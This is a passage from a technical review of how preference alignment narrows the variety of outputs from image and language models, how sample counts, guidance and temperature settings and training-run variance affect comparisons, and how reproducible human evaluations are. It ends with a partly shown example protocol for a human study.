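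Researchers disagree about how direct preference optimization affects the spread of outputs. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that Diffusion-DPO leaves a model's outputs too spread out, because its objective heavily penalises missing any output the ideal model would produce. Their method, DMPO, instead penalises outputs the ideal model would not produce. In a test with points on a plane, the preferred points formed two clusters in a 60:40 ratio, and DMPO concentrated on the larger one. They say DMPO also increases diversity, but their main results cover only preference scores and human choices.

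Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, ran a similar test with eight clusters, four of them labelled as good. Their Diffusion-DPO model lost whole clusters when they trained it for too long. The two results are compatible, since a model can overfit a limited set of examples even when its objective favours spread.

### Measured losses of variety

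To measure diversity, researchers generate several images for each prompt and average the distance between every pair. They usually measure distance with a neural network that compares image features. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses two of these measures, LPIPS and DreamSim. It distinguishes diversity collapse, in which images become alike, from semantic collapse, in which they stop showing recognisable content. A study needs to check for both, because images without recognisable content can still differ greatly from one another.

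Wang and colleagues measured quality and variety in their study of image distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on images generated by another (the teacher). The teacher was a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that other researchers had trained with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The student started as the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and learned from teacher images that had passed an automatic check. The student's figures are averages over three training runs.

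| Model | ImageReward (automatic preference score) | Diversity within a prompt | Diversity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.0144 | 100% |
| Teacher | 1.06 | 0.0108 | 75% |
| Student | 1.22 | 0.0085 | 59% |

Each stage raised the preference score and reduced the variety of outputs. The student model learned by supervised fine-tuning, so a model can come to produce less varied outputs without undergoing reinforcement learning itself.

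Hu and colleagues used the Inception Score, which is high when an image classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three sets of prompts and compared DDPO with their own method, B²-DiffuRL:

| Prompts | Original | DDPO | B²-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals doing human activities | 1.318 | 1.289 | 1.313 |
| Fruit and vegetables in named colours | 1.413 | 1.332 | 1.358 |
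| Objects in named positions | 1.358 | 1.327 | 1.335 |

The drops are larger than they look because the lowest possible Inception Score is 1, not 0. Measured from 1, the score fell by 9%, 20% and 9% on the three sets with DDPO, and by 2%, 13% and 7% with B²-DiffuRL. On the animal prompts, it also fell by 9% with Diffusion-DPO and by 23% with a simpler reinforcement learning method. These figures may understate the change, since the classifier can recognise a bear in either a cartoon or a photograph.

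The evidence for text is less direct. Researchers have counted how many reasoning problems a model can solve within many tries, and a drop after fine-tuning suggests that some routes to a solution have become rare. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of one set of mathematics problems within 128 tries than its tuned version did. This measure would not detect a loss of variety in style or wording.

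### Methods that try to keep variety

B²-DiffuRL changes training in two ways. It starts with the last denoising steps and gradually adds earlier ones, and it branches several images from the same half-finished picture and learns from the best and worst of them. Because these images share a style and layout, the model gains nothing by switching every picture to one style. Eighty people judged how well images from the original model, DDPO and B²-DiffuRL fit the prompt, but not how varied the images were. They chose B²-DiffuRL's images most often on all three sets.

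Chen, Hu and colleagues correct the reward instead. They first keep the generator fixed and learn an adjustment to how the reward model represents the prompt, then train the generator on the adjusted scores. To test such methods, they built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, with 800 each for people's identity, artistic style, layout, and tonal qualities such as exposure. Because each prompt specifies the desired feature, the benchmark tests whether a model can still produce different things on request, and a model could pass it but still produce eight nearly identical pictures for "an apple".

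*Beyond the Dirac Delta* presents DRIFT, a method that leaves out images with extreme rewards, varies the wording of prompts, and adds a reward for differences between images in the same group. The paper reports 3.9% to 81.4% more diversity than other methods at the same level of alignment. The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison, and a model that is more varied than those produced by other fine-tuning methods may still be less varied than its baseline.

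Steering a model while it generates can also reduce variety. Kim and colleagues note that one common approach repeatedly copies the most promising half-finished images and drops the rest, so the final set may contain near-duplicates. Their alternative keeps every image but pulls each one towards the current best, and the layouts in their examples stayed varied.

### Asking people to judge variety

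People find variety hard to judge unless they are asked a specific question. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, using pairs of image sets for which they already knew the right answer. Raters chose the left set, the right set or neither as more diverse, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

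| Question | Accuracy, sets of 4 images | Accuracy, sets of 8 images |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in a named feature, such as colour? | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| The same, after counting the variants in each set | – | 77.9% |

The main study compared five image models on 86 pairs of a subject and a feature, such as apples and their colour. For each prompt, the team generated 20 images per model and randomly drew ten sets of eight from them. Five people judged each comparison. Including pilot tests, 20 raters gave 24,591 judgements, and their agreement was above 0.8 for every pair of models. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, and no other model was significantly more diverse than either.

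The ten sets for a prompt reuse the same 20 images, so they are not independent. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore reduced all the judgements on each subject to one result before testing. They also tried an automatic measure, the Vendi Score, which matched the human verdict about 65% of the time, or 80% when the two models differed more.

The study compared models from different families, but its method would also work for comparing an aligned model with its baseline. Suppose the baseline draws red, green and yellow apples with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and fine-tuning changes these to 90%, 8% and 2%. Raters who saw one apple from each model would see two red ones 54% of the time. If they saw eight from each, they would count an average of 2.5 colours from the baseline and 1.6 from the aligned model.

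### When extra samples change the winner

A model with less varied outputs benefits less from repeated tries. Suppose a baseline succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt, while an aligned model always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest. If a user draws N samples for a prompt and keeps a successful one if there is one, the baseline succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^N, while the aligned model stays at 50%.

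| Samples per prompt | Baseline | Aligned model | Net preference for the aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| 2 | 51% | 50% | −1 point |
| 4 | 76% | 50% | −26 points |
| 8 | 94% | 50% | −44 points |

The last column assumes that raters always prefer a success to a failure and otherwise declare a tie. The aligned model wins clearly with one sample and loses clearly with four, although neither model has changed.

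With one sample per prompt, researchers could not predict how much extra samples would help. A model that always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the rest gives the same kind of data as one that succeeds half the time on every prompt. With four samples per prompt, the second model would succeed at least once on about 94% of prompts, while the first would stay at 50%. For a given average success rate, extra samples help most when the rate is the same on every prompt.

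Researchers can estimate the whole table from one set of judgements. If raters find c acceptable outputs among n samples for a prompt, the chance that k of those samples, picked at random, include an acceptable one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three acceptable images out of ten, the estimate for four tries is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. A single prompt gives a rough figure, but the average over many prompts is an unbiased estimate for any k up to ten.

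### The dispute over reasoning models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports the best-known cases of base models overtaking trained ones when both are given more tries. It used automatically scored tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the mathematics tests, the base models moved ahead as the number of tries reached the tens or hundreds.

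With so many tries, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the working for problems that a model solved in less than 5% of its tries. On one test of school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck explains few of the successes on that test. The researchers conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but adds no new ones.

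The replies dispute how general that conclusion is. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found no crossing for its larger model in competition mathematics, but it did find that training increased the range of logic puzzles that each of its models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, could solve. The paper suggests that such puzzles are rarer in the original training data, which would leave more for the models to learn.

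*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* explains why plain reinforcement learning can stall. The algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Guidance from a teacher on a few problems at the edge of the model's ability produces some successes, which reinforcement learning can then make more common. On this account, the narrowing comes from a particular training method, which developers can change.

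These tests provide little information about the results a user would get in four tries. A solution with a 1% chance on each try appears within 256 tries 92% of the time, but within four tries only 4% of the time. A problem also counts as solved if any answer is correct, so the scores apply only to users who can always pick out a correct answer when there is one, which few can.

### Reversals in image models

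There is much less direct evidence from image models. Wang and colleagues compared one image from their student model with the best of several from its teacher, chosen by an automatic checker. On 430 prompts about counting and positions, the student scored 91.4, while the teacher scored 91.1 with the best of two images and 93.6 with the best of four. Fine-tuning on selected images thus brought a single image from the student to roughly the quality the teacher reached through selection. The researchers did not report a best-of-four score for the student, so the result cannot show whether the models' ranking would change if both had the same number of tries.

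A simple calculation shows when they would. Suppose the baseline's quality on a prompt follows a normal curve, and fine-tuning raises the average by half a standard deviation but shrinks the spread to 60% of its former size. The expected quality of the best image, in the baseline's standard deviations above its average, is then:

| Images per prompt | Baseline | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
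| 4 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.42 |

The aligned model is better for anyone who generates up to five images, and the baseline is better for anyone who generates more. This reversal depends on the spread in image quality. A model might lose half its styles and still produce the same range of quality in those that remain, and then the ranking would not reverse. Finding out whether it reverses for a particular pair of models requires repeated human judgements of several images per prompt.

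### Choosing fair sampling settings

The amount of variety also depends on the sampling settings, so a study must decide whether both models should use the same ones. Using the same temperature does not make two language models equally random. Suppose fine-tuning changed the probabilities of three tokens from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Halving the baseline's temperature would have the same effect, as in the earlier example, so a user could reproduce the difference without the fine-tuned model. Testing the baseline at several temperatures would show whether fine-tuning had done more than a temperature change could.

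*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* used a temperature of 0.6 for both models and top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Both settings make rare answers rarer, which could matter when a model has hundreds of tries. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* advises caution with such results because they are sensitive to these settings.

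Equal treatment can also put the baseline at a disadvantage. The same study prompted its base models without the worked examples that researchers often include, so these models often gave badly formatted answers. This kept the comparison uniform but may have lowered the base models' single-try scores.

The corresponding setting for image models is guidance. At each denoising step, the program predicts the noise once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε_u), and combines the two:

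ε = ε_u + w(ε_c − ε_u)

A larger weight w makes the image follow the prompt more closely but usually reduces variety. Li, Xu and colleagues set w to 7.5 and used 50 steps for every model, including in their human study with 100 prompts. This rule is clear, but 7.5 may suit some of the models better than others. In the human study described earlier, for example, PG-MAP's lead over SDXL was smaller when SDXL used a tuned guidance setting.

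Jiang and colleagues apply the same formula to fine-tuning, replacing ε_u with the original model's prediction and ε_c with the fine-tuned model's. A weight of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the fine-tuned one, and larger values exaggerate what fine-tuning changed. In tests with SDXL, automatic preference scores generally rose until the weight reached about 6 and then fell. The fall was smaller for models with less fine-tuning, so two models that differ only in how long they were trained may need different weights. Higher weights also made the images look less natural.

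An invented example shows how the choice of settings can decide a study. Suppose raters score images out of 100, and the two models respond differently to guidance:

| Guidance weight | Baseline | Aligned model | Aligned model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| 7.5 | 68 | 66 | −2 |
| Each model's better setting | 68 | 70 | +2 |

The first two rows show what happens when a user swaps one model for the other and changes nothing else. The last row applies to users who adjust the settings, and it is the fairest test of what each model can do. For this test, researchers should tune both models' settings with equal effort on prompts outside the main study. Each model's default setting is the natural choice for comparing finished products.

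When variety matters as well as quality, models need to be compared at more than one setting. Jiang and colleagues plot preference scores against diversity over a range of weights. A model that scores higher at every level of diversity is better however much variety the user wants, but if the curves cross, the better model depends on how much variety the user needs.

### Why one training run is weak evidence for a method

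Even with fair settings, a study of one fine-tuned model supports a claim only about that model. Li, Xu and colleagues compared DMPO with several other training methods but used only one fine-tuned model per method. Raters preferred DMPO's images, but part of that preference could be due to a lucky training run.

Hu and colleagues ran every experiment with three seeds, but their diversity tables give one number per method, so readers cannot see how much the runs differed.

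In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues built ten sets of 1,000 training prompts and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each set eight times, using the eight seeds they had drawn in advance. One run took about 13 minutes on two H100 GPUs, so the eight runs for one set took less than two hours.

They scored every model on 1,400 new prompts about counting and positions, with four images per prompt. An AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged whether each image had the right number or arrangement of objects. No person rated the images. The table shows four of the ten training sets, with standard deviations calculated from the published scores.

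| Training prompts | Lowest run | Average | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the student's specific failures | 89.22 | 90.51 | 91.16 | 0.63 |
| Chosen at random | 87.51 | 89.46 | 91.33 | 1.39 |
| With objects the student finds hard | 83.44 | 87.47 | 89.67 | 2.10 |
| Weighted towards weak categories | 82.87 | 86.88 | 89.08 | 1.85 |

Runs on matched prompts scored 3 points higher on average than runs on hard-object prompts, but the best hard-object run scored higher than the worst matched run. A run on random prompts had the highest score in the table. A researcher who trained only one model on each prompt set could have ranked the sets in several different orders.

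Some of this variation comes from sampling the test images rather than from training. With 5,600 images per model, random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 0.4 points. That could account for much of the 0.63 for the matched prompts, but only a little of the 2.10 for the hard objects.

### What resampling prompts leaves out

The comparison between matched and random prompts shows how misleading a single source of error can be. With the same seed for both sets, the matched prompts' lead in the eight runs was 0.24, 0.95, 3.65, 0.25, −0.48, 1.85, 2.12 and −0.15 points, for an average of 1.05. Wang and colleagues calculated two 95% intervals for that average:

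| Source of variation | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|
| Choice of test prompts | 0.60 to 1.52 |
| Choice of training seed | −0.11 to 2.22 |

The lead looks secure when the prompts are resampled, but given the variation between runs, there may be no lead. The same was true of another of the nine comparisons with the matched set. More test prompts would narrow only the interval from resampling prompts. To detect a true lead of 1 point with 80% power, the researchers would need about 17 runs on each set.

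Using the same training seed for both sets did not reliably reduce the variance of the difference. Compared with unrelated runs, the variance was about 16% lower for the random prompts, but 19% higher for the hard objects and 25% higher for the weak categories. These estimates are rough because they come from only eight runs. A shared seed may do little here because the same random order and noise apply to different examples.

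Larger effects stand out clearly from the variation between training runs. When the student trained on teacher images that had passed an automatic check, it scored 5.7 points higher than when it trained on the teacher's first image for each prompt. It scored higher with all eight seeds, and the 95% interval for training seeds was 4.6 to 6.8 points. The gain was 4.4 points with a different student model, Sana, and 5.5 with a different teacher, Qwen-Image, each over three seeds. This is good evidence that the method helps, at least with counting and positions as judged by an AI model.

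Three runs can be enough to detect a large effect. The automatic checker accepted images in which an object floated above the one it should have rested on. Replacing 98 correct training images out of 1,000 with such images lowered accuracy on prompts about contact from 91.2%, 89.1% and 89.3% in the three runs to 79.4%, 77.6% and 71.2%. The runs also differed more from each other after the change.

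Three runs are rarely enough to detect a small effect. A 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average with three runs, compared with 2.4 with eight. When a second AI judge scored three of the runs on matched and random prompts, the lead was 1.7 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 7.4.

Repeating only one stage of training also doesn't show how much the other stages vary between runs. All the main runs used the same Flow-GRPO teacher. The students' average of 90.5 was higher than that teacher's 85.4, but another run of Flow-GRPO might have produced a better or worse teacher.

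### Adding training runs to a human study

In a human study, variation between runs adds another term to the variance of the net preference:

V_run / M

V_run is the between-run variance of the true net preference, and M is the number of fine-tuned models in the study. The V_run term applies when the study aims to measure a training method's effect against a fixed baseline. If the study compares two training methods, each needs its own runs.

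Suppose the true net preference has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. An earlier design, with 1,000 prompts and one judgement each, had a standard error of 2.6 points. If all the images come from one fine-tuned model, the standard error for the method's effect is 5.6 points. If the researchers train five models and use each for 200 of the prompts, this standard error falls to 3.4 points with the same number of judgements.

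The extra work is four more training runs. For a small adapter that trains in 13 minutes, these runs cost far less than collecting more human judgements. For a large language model they may be too expensive, and the study can then report its result as a finding about the one model whose outputs raters saw.

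## What published studies report and what repeat studies found

Many published human evaluations leave out details that readers need to judge how much chance affected the result, such as how many people rated each output. When other teams repeated such studies, the scores and rankings often changed. But most of these repeat studies had new raters judge the original outputs, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the models generated new outputs.

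### Missing details in image and text papers

Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, mostly from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen used only automatic scores. Of the 20 that used human raters, 18 reported the number of samples, but only four reported how many people rated each sample. None reported how well the raters agreed. Many papers used fewer than 100 samples per model, few enough for the ranking to depend on the choice of prompts.

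Most of the papers also didn't explain how they screened their raters, and screening can change the scores considerably. Otani and colleagues tested this with 100 photographs and 100 images from Stable Diffusion. They asked raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to score each image's realism from 1 to 5.

| Raters | Generated images | Photographs | Gap | Agreement on realism |
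|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a long record of approved work | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 2.83 | 4.43 | 1.60 | 0.39 |
| Adults with the site's "Masters" status | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 | 0.53 |

The gap between photographs and generated images doubled even though the images stayed the same. The raters in the first row also worked fastest, at about 12 seconds per task compared with 25 for the Masters, so some of them may not have looked carefully. If a paper describes its raters only as "crowd workers", another team cannot tell which of these results to expect.

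Papers on text generation had similar reporting gaps. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, checked 66 papers against 29 recommended practices for automatic and human evaluation. On average, the papers followed 27% of the practices.

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked at human evaluations. They drew 20 papers at random from 631 and searched the papers, their supplements and any linked files for details of 26 experiments.

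| Detail | Experiments in which it was clear, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Total number of items | 22 |
| Number of raters per item | 19 |
| Total number of raters | 14 |
| Type of rater, such as students or crowd workers | 14 |
| Number of items per rater | 13 |
| Whether raters saw definitions of the qualities to judge | 5 |
| Whether raters received detailed instructions | 3 |
| Whether raters had a training session | 1 |

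The number of raters per item was clear in 73% of these experiments, compared with 20% of the image papers that used human raters. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of experiments and the second is a share of papers.

The same project examined a separate set of 116 papers on text. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 59 of these papers did not make the number of raters clear. Of the 57 that did, 27 had fewer than five raters, which is too few to say much about what other raters would prefer.

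These surveys don't show how often researchers report their seeds. Belz and colleagues recorded 22 properties of each experiment, including the raters' expertise and native language, but not the seed, the temperature or how researchers chose the outputs. The survey findings of Otani and colleagues don't cover seeds either, although the team stated that it had not screened the generated images in its own comparison of four models.

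### Eight recent image studies

Recent image studies differ widely in what they show raters and how they analyse the votes. The table gives selected details of eight examples from 2025 and 2026. It is not a survey, and a detail missing from the table may still be in the paper.

| Study | Outputs | Raters and votes | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 60 prompts, one image per model | 18 raters | Majority vote on each prompt, no interval stated |
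| Pham and colleagues | Images from two fine-tuned models | About 20 raters, five-point scale | Share of judgements won, ties excluded |
| *Alchemist* | Images judged on four aspects of quality | Three trained raters | Majority vote, then a binomial test for each aspect |
| *MOSS-Image Technical Report* | Images for at most 61 tasks in one comparison | 128 votes | Ties count as half a win, intervals ignore links between votes |
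| *PG-MAP* | 62 prompts, one image per method, all with seed 123 | 100 raters, 6,200 judgements | Share of votes won, ties excluded, intervals from resampling prompts |
| *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* | Images for 200 prompts | Three votes per prompt | Every vote counts, intervals from resampling prompts |
| Cisneros-Velarde | 25 pairs for each of three models, with a shared seed in each pair | 33 raters | Average share of pairs won |
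| Albuquerque and colleagues | 20 images per model and prompt, shown in random sets of eight | 20 raters, five per comparison | One result per subject |

*PG-MAP*, Cisneros-Velarde and Albuquerque and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but their designs would also work for an aligned model and its baseline.

Studies differ as much in how they handle seeds as in their statistics, as the rows for *PG-MAP* and Cisneros-Velarde show. Chen and colleagues report the image size, guidance weight and number of denoising steps for their evaluation, but not the seeds used to generate the images that raters saw.

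Reporting percentages without confidence intervals can make a small study look more decisive than it is. Chen and colleagues also compared their model with a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that they had trained with Diffusion-DPO. Their model won 60% of the anime prompts and 66.67% of the concept-art prompts, which means 9 and 10 wins out of 15. If the other prompts were losses, the 95% Wilson intervals run from 36% to 80% and from 42% to 85%. Both intervals include 50%, so either result could easily be due to chance.

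### Why few text studies could be repeated

The most systematic attempt to repeat human evaluations is ReproHum, which covers research on text. Its aim was to find which features of a study make its results easier to reproduce. Researchers at Dublin City University and the University of Aberdeen led the British-funded project, with about 20 partner institutions.

The team searched for papers published between 2018 and 2022 by a leading conference on language technology and its associated journal. It excluded papers without a new human study, as well as studies that would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat, followed people over time or needed specialists such as doctors. It then asked the authors for the missing details. Belz and colleagues describe how quickly the pool shrank:

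| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
| Reported a suitable human study | 116 |
| Had an author who replied | 45 |
| Had an author who supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| Had at least one experiment with every required detail | 15 |

Sixteen authors replied but could not send the outputs or the form raters had filled in. The most common reason was that the researcher, often a graduate student at the time, had since left and nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers could not share their files for business reasons.

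Belz and colleagues estimate that other teams could repeat about 5% of human evaluations from public information alone, and about 20% with the original authors' help. In a random sample of 20 papers, they could find both the outputs and the rating form for only one, which supports the lower figure.

The 15 remaining papers contained 20 experiments. The project chose six, balancing studies with up to five raters against larger ones, and including different levels of difficulty, training and expertise. When the team prepared to repeat them, it found flaws in all but one. Belz and colleagues list the problems without naming the studies:

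- The published figures contained mistakes that made systems look better or worse than they were.
- The number of items in the paper did not match the researchers' files.
- A programming error left the items in a fixed order when the researchers had meant to shuffle them.
- Raters did very different amounts of work, although the paper said they had done equal shares.
- Researchers applied improvised attention checks to only some raters, and kept the earlier work of those who failed.
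- Researchers used the verdicts of a preferred rater instead of averaging everyone's.

Some of these flaws could determine which system won. For example, if one system's outputs always came first, any tendency to favour the first option would look like a preference for that system. A study that relies on one person's verdicts measures that person's taste rather than the average preference, and researchers could choose the person whose answers suit them.

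The project had planned to repeat the six studies exactly and compare the new results with the old ones, but it decided instead to standardise a somewhat larger set of studies, correct their flaws and have each one repeated twice. Comparing the two new results shows whether a corrected procedure gives consistent answers, but does not directly show whether the original study reached the right conclusion.

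Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are. The results also don't show that text studies are worse than image studies, because the team examined these studies far more closely than reviewers or readers normally would, and the surveys described here include no comparable audit of image studies.

### How closely the repeats matched

Researchers have also repeated human evaluations in a series of shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same problem. The series was first called ReproGen and later ReproNLP. In the 2023 edition, teams could repeat a study from a common list, repeat one of their own, or take part in ReproHum. The 2025 edition had an open track and a ReproHum track with 20 selected papers. The organisers chose those papers partly because instructions and detailed results were available, so the papers were probably better documented than most.

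Belz and colleagues compared the results of six repeats from the earlier shared tasks. They measured the difference between scores with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, so identical scores give zero. If a system scored 4 in the original study and 3 in the repeat, the coefficient would be about 20% before a correction for small samples.

The average coefficient was 9 for the closest repeat, between 12 and 29 for four others, and 72 for the last, in which 11 raters replaced the original 25. The lowest value for any single measure was 6, for a simple task in which raters chose between two labels. Most tasks that required more judgement gave less consistent scores.

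The coefficient depends on how researchers number the scale, so these figures need some caution. If researchers subtract 1 from every score, a 4 and a 3 become a 3 and a 2. The difference is still one point, but the coefficient rises from 20 to 28. A low coefficient also does not guarantee that a repeat study will rank the same system first, since a small shift can make two systems with similar scores swap ranks.

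Five of the six repeat studies ranked several systems, and none of the five reproduced every ranking in the original study. Of the 13 rankings, which covered different qualities or groups of raters, three matched the original exactly, three were completely reversed and seven matched in part.

Even a perfectly run repeat can reverse a close result. If the true difference between two systems equals one standard error of the original study, and an independent repeat has the same standard error, the two studies will disagree about the winner 27% of the time. To judge a reversal, readers need to know how certain the original ranking was, as well as how the ranks changed.

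The outcomes of later repeats in ReproHum varied by study. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of a study of explanations for fact-checking. For each of 40 inputs, raters ranked three explanations, two from language models and one reference, by how well they covered the relevant information. The new rankings differed slightly from the originals but supported the main conclusions about the models.

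*ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated a study of how fluent people found generated text, then varied the procedure by recruiting a wider range of raters, asking the same people again at another time and changing the definition of fluency. The results suggested that the original study had collected too few ratings and asked an ambiguous question. The researchers concluded that the original study could not support meaningful comparisons between the systems.

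Those extra tests help explain why a repeat might fail. If people change their own answers from one occasion to the next, recruiting different raters cannot fully explain the failure. If a new definition changes the scores, the original question may have meant different things to different people. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) distinguish variation between samples of items or raters from poor experimental practice, since either can make identical experiments give different results.

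### New judgements and new outputs

A repeat study that reuses the original outputs tests the raters and the procedure, but not how much the result depended on which outputs happened to be sampled. ReproHum designed its repeats this way. The first item Belz and colleagues requested from each author was the set of outputs raters had seen, and the partner laboratories agreed to run each experiment as the original researchers had described it.

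Having new raters judge the same outputs is a sensible way to test whether human judgements are reliable. If the outputs changed too, researchers could not tell whether a different result came from the new raters or the new text.

The earlier study-budget example, with 50 prompts, one pair of images per prompt and 20 raters per pair, shows how much variation such a repeat can miss. If another team repeated the study with the same design, the two net preferences would typically differ by the amounts in the table, given as standard deviations of the difference. The last row adds the variation between training runs from the previous section's example.

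| What is new in the repeat | Question it tests | Typical difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Do other people agree about these images? | 2.8 points |
| Raters and images | Do the same models give the same result again? | 9.4 points |
| Raters, images and prompts | Does the result hold for similar prompts? | 11.3 points |
| Raters, images, prompts and training run | Does the training method give the same result again? | 13.3 points |

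A repeat with new raters but the same images could therefore match the original result closely even if that result was mostly luck. Suppose the two models are equally good on these 50 prompts. In about one study in nine, luck in which images were sampled would be enough to give one model a lead of at least 10 points. If that lead is exactly 10 points, a repeat with 20 new raters per pair would on average find the same lead, with a standard error of only 2 points. The repeat would look like strong confirmation, but new images from the same models would on average show no lead.

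Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a language model in Chatbot Arena, a test that comes close to a human study with regenerated outputs. The gap between the copies' scores corresponds to an expected win rate of 52.4% for one over the other. However, the copies also received different prompts and votes from different people, so the test cannot show how much of the gap came from sampling the answers.

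*WISE* and *TextCanvasBench* isolate the effect of sampling better because they ran image generators repeatedly on the same prompts, so only the images changed. However, automatic scorers judged those images.

Regenerating outputs requires access to the models. Chen and colleagues have released their code and models, so another team could generate new images for the same kind of comparison without repeating the training. If researchers tested a commercial model that the company has since replaced, other teams may be unable to generate new outputs and could then only ask new people to judge the saved ones.

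Repeating the training is harder still, because small differences in training settings can change the results. *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the results of Diffusion-DPO varied considerably with the penalty weight β, and that accuracy on a test set fell late in training. A team that guessed β or the number of training steps could therefore produce a worse model and wrongly conclude that the original finding did not hold. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both values for each of their models.

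A repeat study can separate the effect of new raters from that of new images by showing the same raters a mix of the original pairs and newly generated ones. If they favour the aligned model only on the original pairs, luck or selection in the original images is a likely explanation. If they favour neither model even on the original pairs, the difference between the two studies' results more likely comes from the raters or the procedure.

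One new pair per prompt would be too few, because chance could skew its result as much as the original pair's. In the example, the original study used 1,000 judgements and had a standard error of 6.6 points for its own 50 prompts. A repeat with nine new pairs per prompt and two raters per pair would need 900 judgements for the new images and have a standard error of 3.0 points. Having two raters judge each original pair as well would add 100 judgements, for a total of 1,000.

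## A protocol for comparing an aligned model with its baseline

Suppose a team has fine-tuned the image generator in an illustration app and wants to know whether the app's users would prefer the new model's images. The team can afford 2,400 judgements, plus a few replacements for careless raters. This example and its results are invented, but the same steps would suit most comparisons of an aligned model with its baseline.

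### Defining the question

The team begins by writing down its target quantity:

The protocol measures English-speaking adults' net preference for one unselected image from the aligned model over one unselected image from the baseline. The prompts are like those the app's users write, and both models run at the app's settings (40 steps, guidance weight 4.5).

The result will therefore not cover the best of several images, other settings or a second training run.

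The team also decides that the smallest difference that matters is a net preference of 7 points. If 30% of judgements are ties, that means about 38.5 wins and 31.5 losses in every 100 judgements. Changing the model would alter the look of users' unfinished projects, and the team would not accept that disruption for a smaller gain. The team sets this threshold before anyone judges an image, so that the results cannot influence it.

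### Running a pilot

The team draws 780 prompts at random from those that users have agreed to share, and sets 60 aside for a pilot. For each pilot prompt, it generates two images from each model and arranges them in two pairs. Two of the 24 raters judge each pair, for a total of 240 judgements.

The team then estimates how much of the variation comes from prompts, samples and ratings, using the subtractions described earlier:

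| Scores compared | Observed variance | Amount to subtract | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the same pair | 0.42 | – | Ratings: 0.42 |
| Averages of pairs for the same prompt | 0.40 | 0.42/2 = 0.21 | Samples: 0.19 |
| Averages of prompts | 0.29 | 0.40/2 = 0.20 | Prompts: 0.09 |

The raters' averages also differ slightly more than chance would explain, which suggests that about 0.03 of the rating component comes from raters who generally favor one model.

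In the pilot, raters prefer the aligned model by a net 9 points, with a standard error of about 8. That estimate is too rough for planning, so the team designs the main study to detect a difference of 7 points. The team will not add the pilot's votes to the final result.

### Choosing the numbers of prompts, samples and raters

The team has 720 prompts and 2,160 judgements left. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, it needs a standard error of 2.5 points or less. It compares four designs, each with 2,160 judgements:

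| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Raters per pair | People in the study | Standard error | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 20 | 216 | 5.4 points | 15.1 points |
| 720 | 1 | 3 | 216 | 2.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 720 | 3 | 1 | 108 | 2.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 720 | 3 | 1 | 216 | 2.3 points | 6.5 points |

Only the last design is precise enough. It uses three pairs per prompt, one rater per pair and 216 people who judge ten pairs each. Its power to detect a 7-point difference is about 86%. The pilot's estimates are uncertain, but the power would still be about 78% if either the prompt component or the raters' leanings were twice as large as estimated.

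### Registering the plan

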